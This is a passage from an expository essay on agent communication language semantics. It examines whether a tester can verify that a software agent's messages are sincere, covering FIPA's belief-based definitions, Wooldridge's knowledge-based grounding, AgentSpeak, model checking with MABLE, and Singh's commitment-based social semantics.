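An agent's actions can also be evidence of what it believes. If the seller's agent controls the shop's awning and leaves it folded while announcing rain, the announcement looks suspicious, provided that the agent wants to keep the stock dry. Singh generally held that an observer can try to infer an agent's beliefs from its further messages and actions, but not reliably without significant assumptions about its design and behaviour. Those assumptions may be reasonable within one company, but the commuters'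 assistants know nothing about how the seller built its agent.

### Two objections

People often talk about each other's beliefs without seeing into anyone's mind, and courts decide whether a trader lied without doing so either. It may seem unfair to hold software to a stricter standard.

Singh used the comparison with people for the opposite purpose, arguing that a mentalistic semantics supposes agents can read each other's minds, which people have never been able to do. Courts can judge what someone believed without reading minds because people have much the same senses and memories. If the umbrella seller was standing in the sunshine, a court can assume that he saw it wasn't raining and still remembered it an hour later. Programs from different makers may have little in common inside, and an agent connected to a rain sensor may never read it. Courts also decide on a balance of evidence,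 so two juries can disagree about the same trader, but two laboratories testing the same agent against a technical standard should get the same result. And people often have to guess at intentions to tell what kind of act someone is performing, whereas the performative in an ACL message already specifies the act.

Still, the objection is partly right. The argument shows only that the observer lacks proof, and the observer may well have evidence. For example, an assistant that has caught the hotel's agent in two contradictions would be sensible to book elsewhere.

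The other objection is that outside testing can't settle many ordinary requirements either, yet nobody concludes that those requirements are meaningless. A security standard may require a program to store passwords only in encrypted form, but an outsider can't see how the program stores them. Even when a rule concerns visible behaviour, such as replying to every request within five seconds, no finite number of tests proves that a program will always obey it.

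This seems correct as far as the access problem goes, since requirements about the inside of a program are common and an inspector can usually check them. But an inspector who can recognize an unencrypted password in a password file has no agreed description of what a belief that it is raining looks like in Avi's program. Sincerity is also harder to check than the five-second rule because a single false "inform" doesn't prove that the agent was insincere, as the example of the window cleaner's hose showed, while a single late reply proves that the program broke the rule.

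The case against mentalistic definitions rests mainly on the attribution problem, which supports a narrower conclusion than the talk of mind-reading suggests. No test of the messages of an arbitrary agent from an unknown maker gives a verdict on its sincerity that every competent tester must accept, and publishing its source code would not by itself provide one. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2007), still held that there is in general no way to attribute such mental states to agents. Agents whose makers have agreed on what counts as a belief are an exception to this general claim.

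Labrou and colleagues thought that the conformance problem might have no satisfactory solution. The argument does not support a conclusion that strong, since people can agree on a rule where one is missing. Singh warned that the extra assumptions needed to determine beliefs and intentions unambiguously could end up "essentially killing interoperation", which was the reason for having a standard language.

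## Does it help to read the agent's program?

Suppose the hotel's software firm hands over its code. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked what else a tester would need. He sought a semantics that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms, and he assumed the observer could read the program. This assumption removes the access problem, so if the observer still can't determine whether the agent conforms, the fault is in how the standard defines its messages.

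### A message as a specification

Programmers have long known how to prove that a program meets a specification, for instance that a sorting program always returns its list in order. Wooldridge proposed treating the definition of a message as a specification too. If the standard requires the sender of "inform φ" to believe φ, then "believes φ" is a specification, and the tester has to prove that the program satisfies it whenever it sends the message.

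To state this precisely he defined an agent communication framework, which has these components:

- a program for each agent
- a local state for each agent, which records what is in its memory and which instruction comes next
- a communication language, whose expressions are the messages
- a semantic language, which is the logic in which the standard states its conditions
- interpretations, which connect messages to formulas and formulas to the situations in which they are true.

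In FIPA's case the communication language consists of the 22 message types, and the semantic language is the logic of belief and intention. The interpretation of "inform(no double room under 300 francs)" is a formula that begins with "the sender believes that there is no double room under 300 francs". Agerri (2006) used the same construction, and there the meaning of a formula is the set of models in which it is true. A model here is a complete description of one way the system might be. Conformance then becomes a comparison of two sets:

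```
Program π in local state s respects message m  if and only if
every model that fits π and s is a model of the condition that m expresses
```

A framework is verifiable if some procedure can make this comparison for any of its programs and messages, and always finishes with the right answer. The working definition can't also require the procedure to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. An unsigned online summary of Wooldridge's paper includes that requirement at one point, but it also counts two example frameworks as verifiable while reporting that the check is co-NP-complete in both. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for a co-NP-complete problem.

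A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. The first example uses ordinary propositional logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and statements that are true or false. If an agent fails the test, the proof is an assignment of true and false to the statements that fits the agent's state but makes the condition false. Finding that assignment may be hard, since 50 statements allow about a thousand trillion assignments. The problem is also as hard as any in co-NP, because an agent with no information may send only formulas that are true under every assignment, and recognising such formulas is the standard co-NP-complete problem. The result reported for this example therefore follows from textbook logic.

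The second example adds an operator for knowledge and has the same result, according to the summary. With a single agent, this is again expected. But if formulas can express that one agent knows that another doesn't know something, and so on to any depth, the general problem is in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder (PSPACE). The second result must therefore depend on how the example restricts its formulas or its states. Neither result rules out the check in practice, because programs that solve propositional problems often handle thousands of statements.

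### Undecidable or undefined?

Sources attribute two quite different criticisms of FIPA's standard to Wooldridge. According to the summary, he showed that conformance to FIPA's definitions is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. A thesis on agent programming, *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), also reports that he called the complexity of the check a "major obstacle", but lists this as an additional criticism. When Wooldridge restated his 1998 argument a year later, he based the conclusion on the attribution problem.

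He made both complaints, but the one about attribution has to come first, because a question must be well defined before it can be undecidable. FIPA specified how to get from a message to a formula about beliefs. It did not specify how to get from a program to the formulas about beliefs that are true of it, so one of the two sets in the comparison is missing. For example, nothing defines when an old program, wrapped so that it can exchange messages with agents, believes anything, so a tester would have nothing to compute even with the source code, a fast computer and unlimited time.

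KQML had the same gap, which Labrou and Finin acknowledged when they wrote that their description of an agent in terms of beliefs and desires was "only intended as a way of viewing the agent". They held that an agent believes P if P is true for that agent or the agent can prove it, in whatever language the agent uses internally. This definition at least refers to something inside the program, but it lets each designer decide what "true for the agent" means.

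Undecidability is also too common to count specifically against FIPA. It affects the language that Wooldridge proposed in 1999 as a remedy. Programs in his model have variables that can hold natural numbers of any size, and a few such variables are enough to carry out any computation. A program could run a calculation and, if the calculation ever ends, inform another agent that 2 + 2 = 5. This program conforms only if the calculation never ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a calculation will end. The 1999 language therefore fails the 1998 definition of verifiability, unless one limits the size of the variables and simplifies the content of the messages.

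Wooldridge claimed more modestly that the new language makes verification "a realistic possibility", and he supported this with a program that he said could be proved to conform. Software engineers work under the same limitation. No procedure can verify every program, but they can often verify the one they care about, provided they know what they are trying to prove.

### Knowledge as indistinguishable states

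The remedy is a grounded semantics, in which the states of a program determine the meaning of the mental terms. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) called a theory computationally grounded if it can be interpreted in terms of a concrete model of computation. The usual logic of belief fails this test because, as Agerri complained, it isn't clear what in a computer system would determine which possible worlds are compatible with an agent's beliefs.

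Wooldridge borrowed a notion from the theory of distributed computing that does have a counterpart in the agent's program. He modelled a system as several programs running together. Each program's local state consists of its own variables and its position in its code, and the local states together make up the global state. At each step one program executes one instruction, which can change only that program's variables and position.

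Two global states are indistinguishable to agent i if i's local state is the same in both. The agent then has exactly the same information in each, however much the rest of the system differs. Write g ~_i g′ for this relation. Knowledge is defined as follows:

```
K_i φ is true in g   if and only if   φ is true in every g′ such that g ~_i g′
```

Agent i knows φ if φ is true in every system state compatible with i's memory. This definition has the same structure as the logic of belief, but the program determines which worlds are accessible.

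Take the weather service's agent, which reports rain when the sensor on its roof is wet. The weather and the window cleaner have to be in the model too, as further programs or, in Agerri's version, as a separate component for the environment. Let the system have three possible states, assuming that the cleaner stays at home when it rains:

| Global state | Rain | Hose on | Agent's memory | Does the agent know whether it is raining? |
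|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Yes | No | Sensor wet | No |
| g2 | No | Yes | Sensor wet | No |
| g3 | No | No | Sensor dry | Yes, it knows that it is not |

The agent can't distinguish g1 from g2. It is raining in only one of them, so the agent doesn't know in either state that it is raining. It does know in both that its sensor is wet. Anyone can work this out from the table, and two laboratories would get the same result, which FIPA's definitions could not ensure.

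With this definition in hand, Wooldridge replaced "believes" with "knows" in the rule for informing:

```
do_i(inform_i,j(φ)) ⇒ K_i φ
```

If agent i informs j that φ, then i knows φ. The agent does not have to store φ in a database or in a variable with that name, so a simple Java program can meet or violate this condition, just as an agent with an explicit belief store can.

The definition explains why he replaced belief instead of grounding it. Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so the agent always considers the actual state possible, and whatever it knows is true. Allowing a false belief would require excluding the actual state, but the local state doesn't indicate which states to exclude. In g2, an agent that falsely believes it is raining would have to consider g1 possible and rule out g2, but "sensor wet" gives no reason to favour either state.

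Agerri tried to ground the other attitudes as well. In that framework, belief is defined by the points in the system's history that the agent considers possible, goals by the histories it wants, and intentions by the histories in which it performs certain actions. These are all sets of computational states, which is an improvement on abstract worlds. But while the program itself determines the set for knowledge, belief still needs a rule for working out from the program's variables which points the agent considers possible.

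### A program that conforms

Wooldridge illustrated the method with a program of eight lines, which has one variable, x, and sends messages to an agent j. In plain words, its instructions are:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Set x to 5 |
| 1 | If x is 5, jump to line 3 |
| 2 | Inform j that x is not 5 |
| 3 | Send j a "refrain" message, undertaking not to inform it that x is above 6 until x is 7 |
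| 4 | If x is above 6, jump to line 7 |
| 5 | Add 1 to x |
| 6 | Return to line 4 |
| 7 | Inform j that x is above 6 |

The "refrain" message on line 3 is one of two types that Wooldridge added for undertakings about the future. To send it properly, the program must know that it will behave as it undertakes to. The program runs as follows:

| Step | Line | What the program does | Value of x afterwards |
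|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Sets x to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | Finds that x is 5 and jumps to line 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | Sends the "refrain" message | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | Finds that x is not above 6 and goes on | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | Adds 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | Returns to line 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | Finds that x is not above 6 and goes on | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | Adds 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | Returns to line 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | Finds that x is above 6 and jumps to line 7 | 7 |
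| 11 | 7 | Informs j that x is above 6 | 7 |

Of the three messages to check, the last is the easiest. When the program reaches line 7, x is 7, and x is part of the program's local state. Every global state that the program can't distinguish from the actual one therefore also has x = 7, so x is above 6 in all of them and the program knows it. Wooldridge wrote the rule behind this step as (x_i = n) ⇒ K_i(x_i = n), which means a program knows the values of its own variables.

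The "refrain" message is about the future, so the tester must check what can happen after line 3. No other program can change x or move this program to another line. From line 3 with x at 5, the only route to line 7 goes through the loop, and the program leaves the loop only once x has reached 7. This holds in every state where the program has the same local state, so the program knows it. If the other programs prevent this one from ever taking another step, it sends nothing and so still refrains.

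Line 2 never runs, because x is always 5 when the program reaches line 1. If x had been something else, the agent would have known that too, and the message would have conformed.

A small bug would make the program fail the test. If line 4 checked whether x is above 5, the program would leave the loop with x at 6 and falsely inform j that x is above 6. It would also break its earlier undertaking, since x would not yet have been 7.

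Wooldridge only sketched the proof, which he called "straightforward, although somewhat lengthy". The tester first derives a large formula, called the theory of the system, that describes every possible run of the system, and then proves that the rules for the messages follow from it. Later tools automated checks of this kind. The example is a favourable case, though, because both "inform" messages are about the program's own variable. Other agents send messages about things outside their programs, such as hotel rooms or rain.

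### An honest mistake becomes a breach

Replacing belief with knowledge has a significant drawback for messages about the world, because an agent can then break the rule through an honest mistake. On Friday the weather agent wrongly reported rain because of the window cleaner's hose. It was sincere but mistaken under the natural reading of FIPA's definition, whereas under Wooldridge's it broke the rule, since nobody can know something that is false.

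The same agent also broke the rule on Monday and Wednesday, when it really was raining. Its local state on those days was the same as on Friday, so it couldn't rule out the hose and didn't know that it was raining. The umbrella seller's agent, which had no information about the weather, broke the rule on the same three days. The tester therefore gives the honest agent and the dishonest one the same verdicts, even after reading both programs.

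The example generalizes. For messages about the present state of the system, a program follows Wooldridge's rule for "inform" exactly when it can never send a false one. If the program follows the rule, it knows what it sends, so what it sends is true. Conversely, suppose that a program's messages are true in every possible run, and that it sends φ at some moment. Whether it can send φ depends only on its local state, which consists of its own variables and its position in the code. If φ were false in another reachable state with the same local state, the program could send φ there too, and that message would be false. So φ is true in every reachable state that the program can't distinguish from the actual one, which means that the program knows φ.

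So the rule could drop the word "knows" and require that no "inform" is ever false. That requirement is definite, and a tester with enough information can check it, but it demands guaranteed accuracy instead of sincerity. In the case of the traveller who paid 450 francs when the hotel had doubles at 280, it mattered under FIPA's definition whether the hotel's agent was hiding the cheaper room or using last week's price list. Under Wooldridge's, the agent is in breach either way. A traveller might well prefer this, as buyers often prefer a warranty to a seller's good faith. But a firm could hardly agree to it if its agent relies on a sensor that can fail or a database that can be out of date.

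The firm can make its agent conform by having it claim less. The weather agent can send "my sensor is wet", and the hotel's agent can send "my database lists no double under 300 francs". If the database does list one, the message is false, and a tester with the program and its memory can prove it. The repair is most useful here because it catches lies about the sender's own records. The receiver must still judge how far to trust those records, and a hotel can still list its cheap rooms in a different program.

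The requirements for undertakings become stricter too. Wooldridge's other new message type, "commit", assures the receiver that the sender will perform an action before some condition becomes true, and the sender must know that it will. Wooldridge's comments say that the action may never happen if the condition never arises, but his printed formula is stronger and requires the action to happen eventually. Under either version, the agent that agreed on Monday morning to find out a price, and lost the goal when its list overflowed, should not have sent the message if a full list can ever make it break its commitment, because it didn't know on Monday morning that it would keep it.

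Taken literally, the formula might rule out every commitment, because Wooldridge's model allows runs in which the other programs take all the steps and this one never gets another turn. Designers usually exclude such runs by assuming fairness, which Agerri describes as an attempt to guarantee that a process that repeatedly requests a resource eventually gets it. A program on a crowded server has this guarantee only if the server's operator provides it.

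### Agents that know too much

The definition requires too much for an agent to know something about the outside world, but it also greatly overstates the agent's ability to reason. Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, just as FIPA's agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If φ is true in all the indistinguishable states, so is every consequence of φ, whether or not the agent could ever work it out.

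For "inform" this does little harm, since it lets agents send true messages that they happened to guess. For questions it is worse. Wooldridge's rule for "ask-whether" is that the sender must know neither φ nor its opposite:

```
do_i(ask-whether_i,j(φ)) ⇒ ¬(K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ)
```

Suppose a small program holds a 300-digit number and needs to ask a larger computer whether it is prime. The number is in the program's memory, so it is the same in every state that the program can't distinguish from the actual one, and it is prime either in all of those states or in none. The program therefore "knows" the answer and may not ask. No agent could properly ask another program to do a calculation on the agent's own data, even though this is one of the more obvious reasons to contact another program.

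In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan considered a case in which only one global state of the system contains the agent's present local state, and only one state can follow it. By this definition, the agent then knows exactly what the whole system's next state will be, including the memories of all the other agents. They denied that this attribution of knowledge is grounded, because even in a completely deterministic system the agent need not have any such information. The definition is stated in terms of program states, as grounding requires, but it attributes to the program knowledge of facts about the system that only an outside observer could use.

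The knowledge operator in the 1999 formulas compares moments within a single run of the system, whereas the theory behind it compares states across all possible runs. An agent that counts its own steps never returns to an earlier local state in the same run, so under these formulas it knows whatever stays the same between two of its steps. A traveller's assistant with such a counter would break the rule for questions by asking the hotel whether it has a room, unless the answer changed while the assistant was waiting for its turn. Comparing states across all runs removes this result, but not the one about prime numbers.

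### The rest of the system

To find out what the weather agent knows, the tester needed the table of global states, which included the window cleaner. Reading the agent's own program would not have revealed the hose. Wooldridge's method likewise derives the formula that describes the system's possible runs from all the programs together, not just from the one under test.

Even with the eight-line program, whether the system follows the rules depends partly on the receiver, j, for which Wooldridge gave no program. In his language, a sender waits until the receiver executes an instruction to receive, and the rules require every message to be received. If j never executes that instruction, the eight-line program sends its "refrain" message and waits on line 3 forever, so the system breaks the rules even though nothing is wrong with the eight lines.

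In an open system, the tester would need the programs of all the competing firms, including those that join after the test, and a model of everything in the surroundings that could affect a sensor. A new agent can change what an existing agent knows even though the existing agent's code stays the same. The tester could be cautious and assume that anything outside the program may happen, but then every agent knows little more than the contents of its own memory and what follows from them, and messages about rain or hotel rooms automatically fail the check. In *Verification and Compliance Testing*, Guerin and Pitt (2003) based their framework on the available information, asking which kinds of check are possible when the tester has the agents' internals, their observable behaviour or the rules they are supposed to follow. Wooldridge's check needs the internals of every agent involved.

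Alechina and Logan considered this definition roundabout, because what an agent knows should depend on its own local state, yet the tester has to examine every global state that shares it. They proposed a fixed translation directly from memory to beliefs. For example, if the memory location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees outside. All readings above 20 could translate into the single belief that it is warm, and if the sensor fails and the location is empty, the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

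The tester needs only the agent's memory and the translation. Since the translation takes no account of the real weather, the agent's beliefs can be false, and the weather agent can again be sincerely wrong about the hose. The agent also doesn't automatically believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can ask whether its number is prime. An agent whose two sensors disagree may hold contradictory beliefs, which FIPA's logic ruled out.

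But someone has to write the translation, and the program doesn't determine it. Alechina and Logan acknowledged this in a footnote about the two sensors. The beliefs contradict each other only if they are about the temperature outside, since both are true if they are about the sensors' readings. Whether the thermostat with a candle under its sensor sent a sincere message depended on the same choice. An agent's designer can make that choice in advance and build the agent around it, but a tester who receives a finished program from a stranger can't tell from the code which translation is right.

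## Can agents be built so that their beliefs can be checked?

The designer of a programming language can decide what counts as an agent's belief before anyone writes the agent. Suppose the language stores beliefs and intentions as separate data, and every program written in it uses them in the same way. A tester who knows the language then knows where to find an agent's beliefs and intentions, which solves the attribution problem for agents written in that language.

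AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is such a language. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and plans. A belief is a simple statement such as commander(r2), labelled with its source: "percept" if the agent perceived it, "self" if one of the agent's own plans added it, or the sender's name if another agent sent it. A plan has a triggering event, a list of beliefs the agent must hold for the plan to apply, and a series of steps. An intention is a stack of plans that the agent has started to carry out.

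Rao's original language had no messages. Vieira, Wooldridge and their colleagues added them and defined exactly how each type changes the agent that receives it. In their version, an agent believes a statement if it matches an entry in the agent's store of beliefs, so a tester can check a belief by looking it up. This also removes the computational problem, because the agent doesn't automatically believe everything that follows from its entries.

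### One message between two robots

In their main example, a robot called r1 watches a burning building from a helicopter, and r2 commands the firefighting robots on the ground. One of r1's plans is:

```
+spreading(D) : commander(R) <- .send(R, tell, spreading(D)).
```

When r1 comes to believe that the fire is spreading in direction D, and believes that R is the commander, it tells R about the fire. "Tell" is AgentSpeak's equivalent of "inform". If the fire moves south, the two robots change as follows.

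| Event | Change in r1 | Change in r2 |
|---|---|---|
| r1 sees the fire move south | Adds spreading(south) to its beliefs | None |
| r1 selects the plan | Gains an intention to carry it out | None |
| r1 carries out the "send" step | Puts the message in its outbox and deletes the step from the intention | None |
| The network delivers the message | Outbox is empty | Message is in the inbox |
| r2 processes the message | None | Adds spreading(south)[r1] to its beliefs, which can trigger its own plans |

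The label [r1] records who sent the information. r2 then follows one of its plans and orders the nearest robot to the south side of the building. Before r2 processes any message, a function supplied by its programmer checks whether the message is socially acceptable, for example whether r1 is a source worth listening to. If the message is unacceptable, r2 discards it.

Sending has no comparable filter, so the language leaves sincerity to the programmer. The rule requires only that the next step of the current intention be a "send", whatever the sender believes. If the programmer changed the plan so that r1 reported a fire in the north whenever it saw one in the south, all the rules would work as before and r2 would store spreading(north)[r1]. Vieira and colleagues acknowledged that the label is only an indication of what the sender believed, unless something else guarantees that agents are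 truthful.

Answers to questions are an exception, because the language itself generates them from the agent's beliefs. If r2 sends r1 an "ask-if" message and r1 accepts it, the reply is "tell" if r1's beliefs contain a matching entry and "untell" if they don't. r1's programmer can't write a plan that gives a different answer. The match ignores the source label, though, so r1 would also confirm something it had only heard from another robot.

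The language makes a lie easy to identify even where it doesn't enforce sincerity. Any tester who opened the dishonest r1 would find an entry for the south and none for the north. If the umbrella seller rewrote the rush-hour agent in AgentSpeak, the agent would announce rain without having any entry about rain.

The seller could get around this by adding a step that stores "raining" just before the message goes out, the trick that Singh's example made possible. AgentSpeak allows this, and Vieira and colleagues used the same step innocently in three short plans that let two agents reach a shared belief. An agent that doesn't yet believe P adds P to its own beliefs, tells the other agent, and asks it to do the same. Neither agent checks whether P is true. Vieira and colleagues proved that both agents can come to believe P, and to believe that the other does, as long as they accept each other's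 messages and eventually carry out every task.

The source labels offer some protection. The seller's extra entry would have the label "self", so a standard could require that any report of rain be based on an entry marked "percept". But the code that turns sensor readings into percepts is outside the AgentSpeak interpreter, and the seller writes that code too.

The semantics also has no message types for promises. The agent in the example agreed to find out a price for Harry and then ran out of room for the goal, so we can't use the semantics to tell whether it was sincere.

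### Checking every run

Inspecting an agent's belief store at one moment shows whether one message is sincere, but a conformance test has to cover every message the agent could send. Model checking can do this. A model checker is a program that takes a finite description of a system and a property the system should have, then explores every state the system can reach, following each possible choice and each order in which the agents might act. It prints a counterexample if it finds a run that violates the property, and if it finishes without finding one, the property holds in all runs. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the system, which makes large systems hard to check.

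Huget and Wooldridge applied the technique to message definitions in a two-page conference paper, *Model checking for ACL compliance verification* (2003). Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006). Their language, MABLE, looks much like the programming language C, but its agents also store beliefs, desires and intentions, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. The MABLE compiler translates a program and the properties to check into the input of an existing model checker, SPIN.

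MABLE keeps the definitions of messages in a separate file, so a developer can change what "inform" requires without touching the agents. One version is:

```
i: inform(j, phi)
(believe i phi)
(believe j (intend i (believe j phi)))
```

The second line is the condition for sending, and the third is what the receiver believes afterwards. Under this definition, an agent that reaches an "inform" whose content it doesn't believe stops and waits until it does, possibly forever, so the language enforces sincerity. If the developer replaces the second line with 1, which stands for "true", the agent sends the message whether or not it believes the content, and its sincerity has to be checked.

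In Wooldridge and colleagues' demonstration, two agents each hold three beliefs about the values of variables, and each sends the other one of its beliefs, without the program fixing which one. The model checker confirmed that whenever agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that a is 10, agent 1 believes that a is 10. When they deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief and set the sending condition to 1 (always true), the property failed.

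This does test sincerity and gives a definite result, although anyone could have worked out the answer by reading the two short programs. The test also covers only the first half of FIPA's precondition. Wooldridge and colleagues quoted the whole definition, but the property they checked left out what the sender believes about the receiver's view.

Their larger example was the Contract Net, a standard procedure in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid, and the manager picks one of them. The program, with one manager and two bidders, was about 250 lines long. They reported verifying that the task always goes to some agent and that an agent eventually does it for a different reward. Each property took about six minutes to check on a 500 MHz computer. Neither property concerns sincerity, and the formulas match these descriptions poorly. The reward formula requires only that the offered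 reward, which is always 5, be less than a variable that the program sets to 65,535 before it compares the bids, so it is true whatever the bidders do. The printed program also allows both bidders to refuse the task because they are too weak for it. Nobody gets the task in that case, so the first property should fail. Model checking is exhaustive, but a person still has to check that the formula expresses the intended requirement.

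In *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended the approach to a family of belief-desire-intention languages. They built a common Java layer on which developers can write an interpreter for each language, and connected it to a model checker for Java programs. The interpreters for two existing languages took about one week and two weeks to write. A tester can then state properties such as "this agent eventually believes that it has won", even for a system whose agents use different languages.

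They checked Contract Net systems with up to six agents, and several auctions. In one auction, an agent that would have lost persuades another to pool their bids of 100 and 150 to beat a rival's 200. With three bidders and one task, the Contract Net had between 79 and 294 states, depending on the property being checked, and the number grew exponentially as they added agents. Checking one property of two robots that collect and burn garbage on a five-by-five grid took nine hours, although there were only 23,655 states. An earlier system that worked only for AgentSpeak had used SPIN to check the same property in 65 seconds, with 333,413 states. The long running time therefore came largely from the tool, which had to simulate many low-level Java instructions for each step an agent took.

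The properties that Dennis and colleagues reported don't include the sincerity condition on a message. Their property language also excludes beliefs about other agents' beliefs, so it can't express the second half of FIPA's precondition for "inform".

Both tools need a closed system, so the tester has to model the agents' surroundings, as with Wooldridge's knowledge-based rule. Under that rule, a cautious model made every report of rain fail, but it doesn't cause that problem here. The tester can let the weather agent's sensor read wet or dry at any time and still check that the agent reports rain only when "raining" is in its store.

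### Agents that act on FIPA's definitions

Model checkers examine agents from outside, but France Télécom, where Arcol came from, also tried putting FIPA's definitions inside the agents. *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* (Pautret, 2006) describes the company's add-on for JADE, a Java platform for building FIPA agents. JADE alone made no explicit use of messages' formal meanings. The add-on gives an agent a belief base and a table listing the precondition and effect of every action it can perform, including sending FIPA's message types.

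Before the agent sends an "inform", the add-on looks up the feasibility precondition and checks it against the belief base. If the precondition doesn't hold, the agent records a "feasibility failure" instead of sending the message. The same check applies to "request", "confirm" and "disconfirm", from which FIPA built most of its other message types. This helps an honest programmer avoid sending claims that the agent doesn't believe.

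When a message arrives, the add-on derives the message's precondition and rational effect, much as Harry did when Sally told him about the rain. The programmer decides whose beliefs and goals the agent adopts. In the demonstration, a temperature sensor agent accepts what other agents tell it except about the temperature, and an agent representing a son adopts only his mother's intentions, so it refuses requests from everyone else.

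The definitions save a good deal of programming. An agent whose own code is a single empty class can reply "not-understood" to an invalid message. If another agent informs it that the temperature is 10 and later asks for the temperature, it answers 10. But it may still answer 10 after someone informs it that the temperature is 11, unless the programmer adds a rule that there can be only one temperature at a time. The programmer must also write the agent's reactions to proposals and calls for proposals, which Pautret noted can't be computed from the formal definitions.

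The add-on also chooses actions by their effects. One agent in the demonstration forms the intention to wear trousers when it believes that the temperature is not above 20 degrees, and finds in its table that "put on" has this effect. It can choose a message in the same way, which is what attracted designers to these definitions. The best case for a mentalistic semantics is that its definitions tell a programmer how to build an agent that asks sensible questions and gives consistent answers. This is true whether or not an outsider can verify anything.

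The safeguard does little to restrain a dishonest programmer, because the programmer controls the belief base. Programmers can write filters that determine how the base answers a query. A useful filter in the demonstration lets an agent that has stored an exact temperature also believe that the temperature is above any lower figure. The hotel's programmer could write a filter that makes the agent believe there is no double room under 300 francs, whatever the booking records contain. The add-on would then find that the precondition holds and send the message.

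### The cost in freedom

Singh (1998) objected in *Agent Communication Languages* that definitions of this kind restrict how people may build their agents. He wanted a standard to preserve "design autonomy", each builder's freedom to choose an agent's internal construction. Many hotels won't adopt a standard that requires them to rewrite their reservation programs in AgentSpeak before the traveller's assistant can talk to them.

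The designers of these languages largely accepted the point. Vieira and colleagues wrote that their semantics is formally limited to AgentSpeak agents and that systems that mix different kinds of agents can't adopt it directly. Wooldridge and colleagues argued that programmers should ideally use the tools they prefer, without anyone imposing "a programming regime on them". They offered MABLE's resemblance to C as a step in that direction, but a hotel would still have to write its agent in MABLE.

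A hotel could instead keep its old program and put a small AgentSpeak agent in front of it to handle messages. That agent would have beliefs that can be checked, but the program that holds the room data would not, so the test would miss the part of the software where more could be hidden.

Dennis and colleagues supported several languages, which gives builders more choice but brings back some of the disagreement about what a belief is. Each language can supply its own procedure for deciding whether an agent believes something, so an agent that has stored X and "X implies Y" may be sincere in reporting Y under one language but not under another.

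Singh's objection seems decisive against a universal standard that prescribes one language, but it is weaker where somebody controls which agents are admitted. A company can require its own agents to use a common language. The operator of an online hotel market could require one of every agent that trades there, if enough travellers preferred a market with checked agents. Hotels that wanted to trade there would lose some freedom in how they design their agents, but other hotels would not.

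### Which program is running?

Even if the market operator does this and the hotel submits an AgentSpeak program that passes every check, the hotel can run a different program. Travellers see only the running program's messages, so they still face the access problem and have to trust that this program is the one the operator checked.

Even an honest firm can have this problem, since it may run a different version from the one it checked. Wooldridge and colleagues hoped to generate Java code automatically from verified MABLE programs. They wrote that one could then claim "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" that the Java system respects FIPA's semantics. They needed the qualification because a translation error could make the Java system send a message that the checked program would never have sent. Every later repair to the Java code would also need a new check.

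The operator could run all the agents on its own computers, using the code it has checked. Travellers would then have to trust the operator instead of each hotel, which may be a reasonable trade. But a hotel's agent would still get its beliefs about rooms from the hotel. If the hotel leaves its cheap doubles off the list it supplies, the agent will sincerely inform the traveller that there are none, and inspecting its program or its beliefs will not reveal a breach.

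## Does defining messages by public commitments solve the problem?

Under the social semantics that Singh proposed, a message's meaning is the commitments its sender makes to others by sending it. An observer can therefore compare the message with the facts without knowing what the sender believed. For example, if a hotel leaves its cheap doubles off the list it gives its agent, the agent can overcharge a traveller while believing every message it sends. The hotel's side would still be accountable for the overcharge.

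The basic notion is the social commitment, an obligation that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor). Each commitment also has a content, which must be or become true, and a context, the group whose rules apply to the two agents. The notation C(x, y, G, p) means that x is committed to y, within group G, to p being or becoming true. Earlier work in AI used "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence with its own beliefs or intentions, but Singh's commitments are always to another agent.

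Sending the message creates the commitment, whatever the sender had in mind. Singh compared this to an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to bid. Pressing "submit" in an online shop likewise authorises a charge to the customer's card.

### Three commitments in every message

Singh took the details from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Singh's summary, anyone who communicates something implicitly makes three "validity claims": that it is true (the objective claim), that the speaker is sincere (the subjective claim), and that the speaker is justified in communicating it (the practical claim). A listener can challenge any of them. Singh turned each claim into a commitment, so an "inform" or a "promise" creates three commitments.

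| Claim | inform(x, y, p) | promise(x, y, p) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | C(x, y, p) | C(x, y, RFp) |
| Subjective | C(x, y, xBp) | C(x, y, xIFp) |
| Practical | C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p) | C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇝ RFp) |

Here xB means "x believes that" and xI means "x intends that". F means "eventually" and R means "in the course of events that actually happens", so RFp means that p will actually come about. The sign ⇝ is a strong form of "if … then". Singh left the group G out of the formulas to save space, except where it is the creditor.

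When Sally informs Harry that it is raining, she commits herself to him that it is raining and that she believes it. She also makes a practical commitment to the group, which in Singh's English version is that she has reason to know what she says. Her subjective commitment, that she believes it is raining, has the same content as FIPA's sincerity condition, but she can inform Harry without believing it. If she is lying, she has still informed him, as Searle would have agreed, but she has broken a commitment to him.

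With a promise, the objective commitment is to something the sender has yet to bring about. If the agent whose list of goals overflowed had sent Harry this "promise" instead of FIPA's "agree", it would still be committed to giving him the price he asked for, whatever it had intended.

### A price quote on the record

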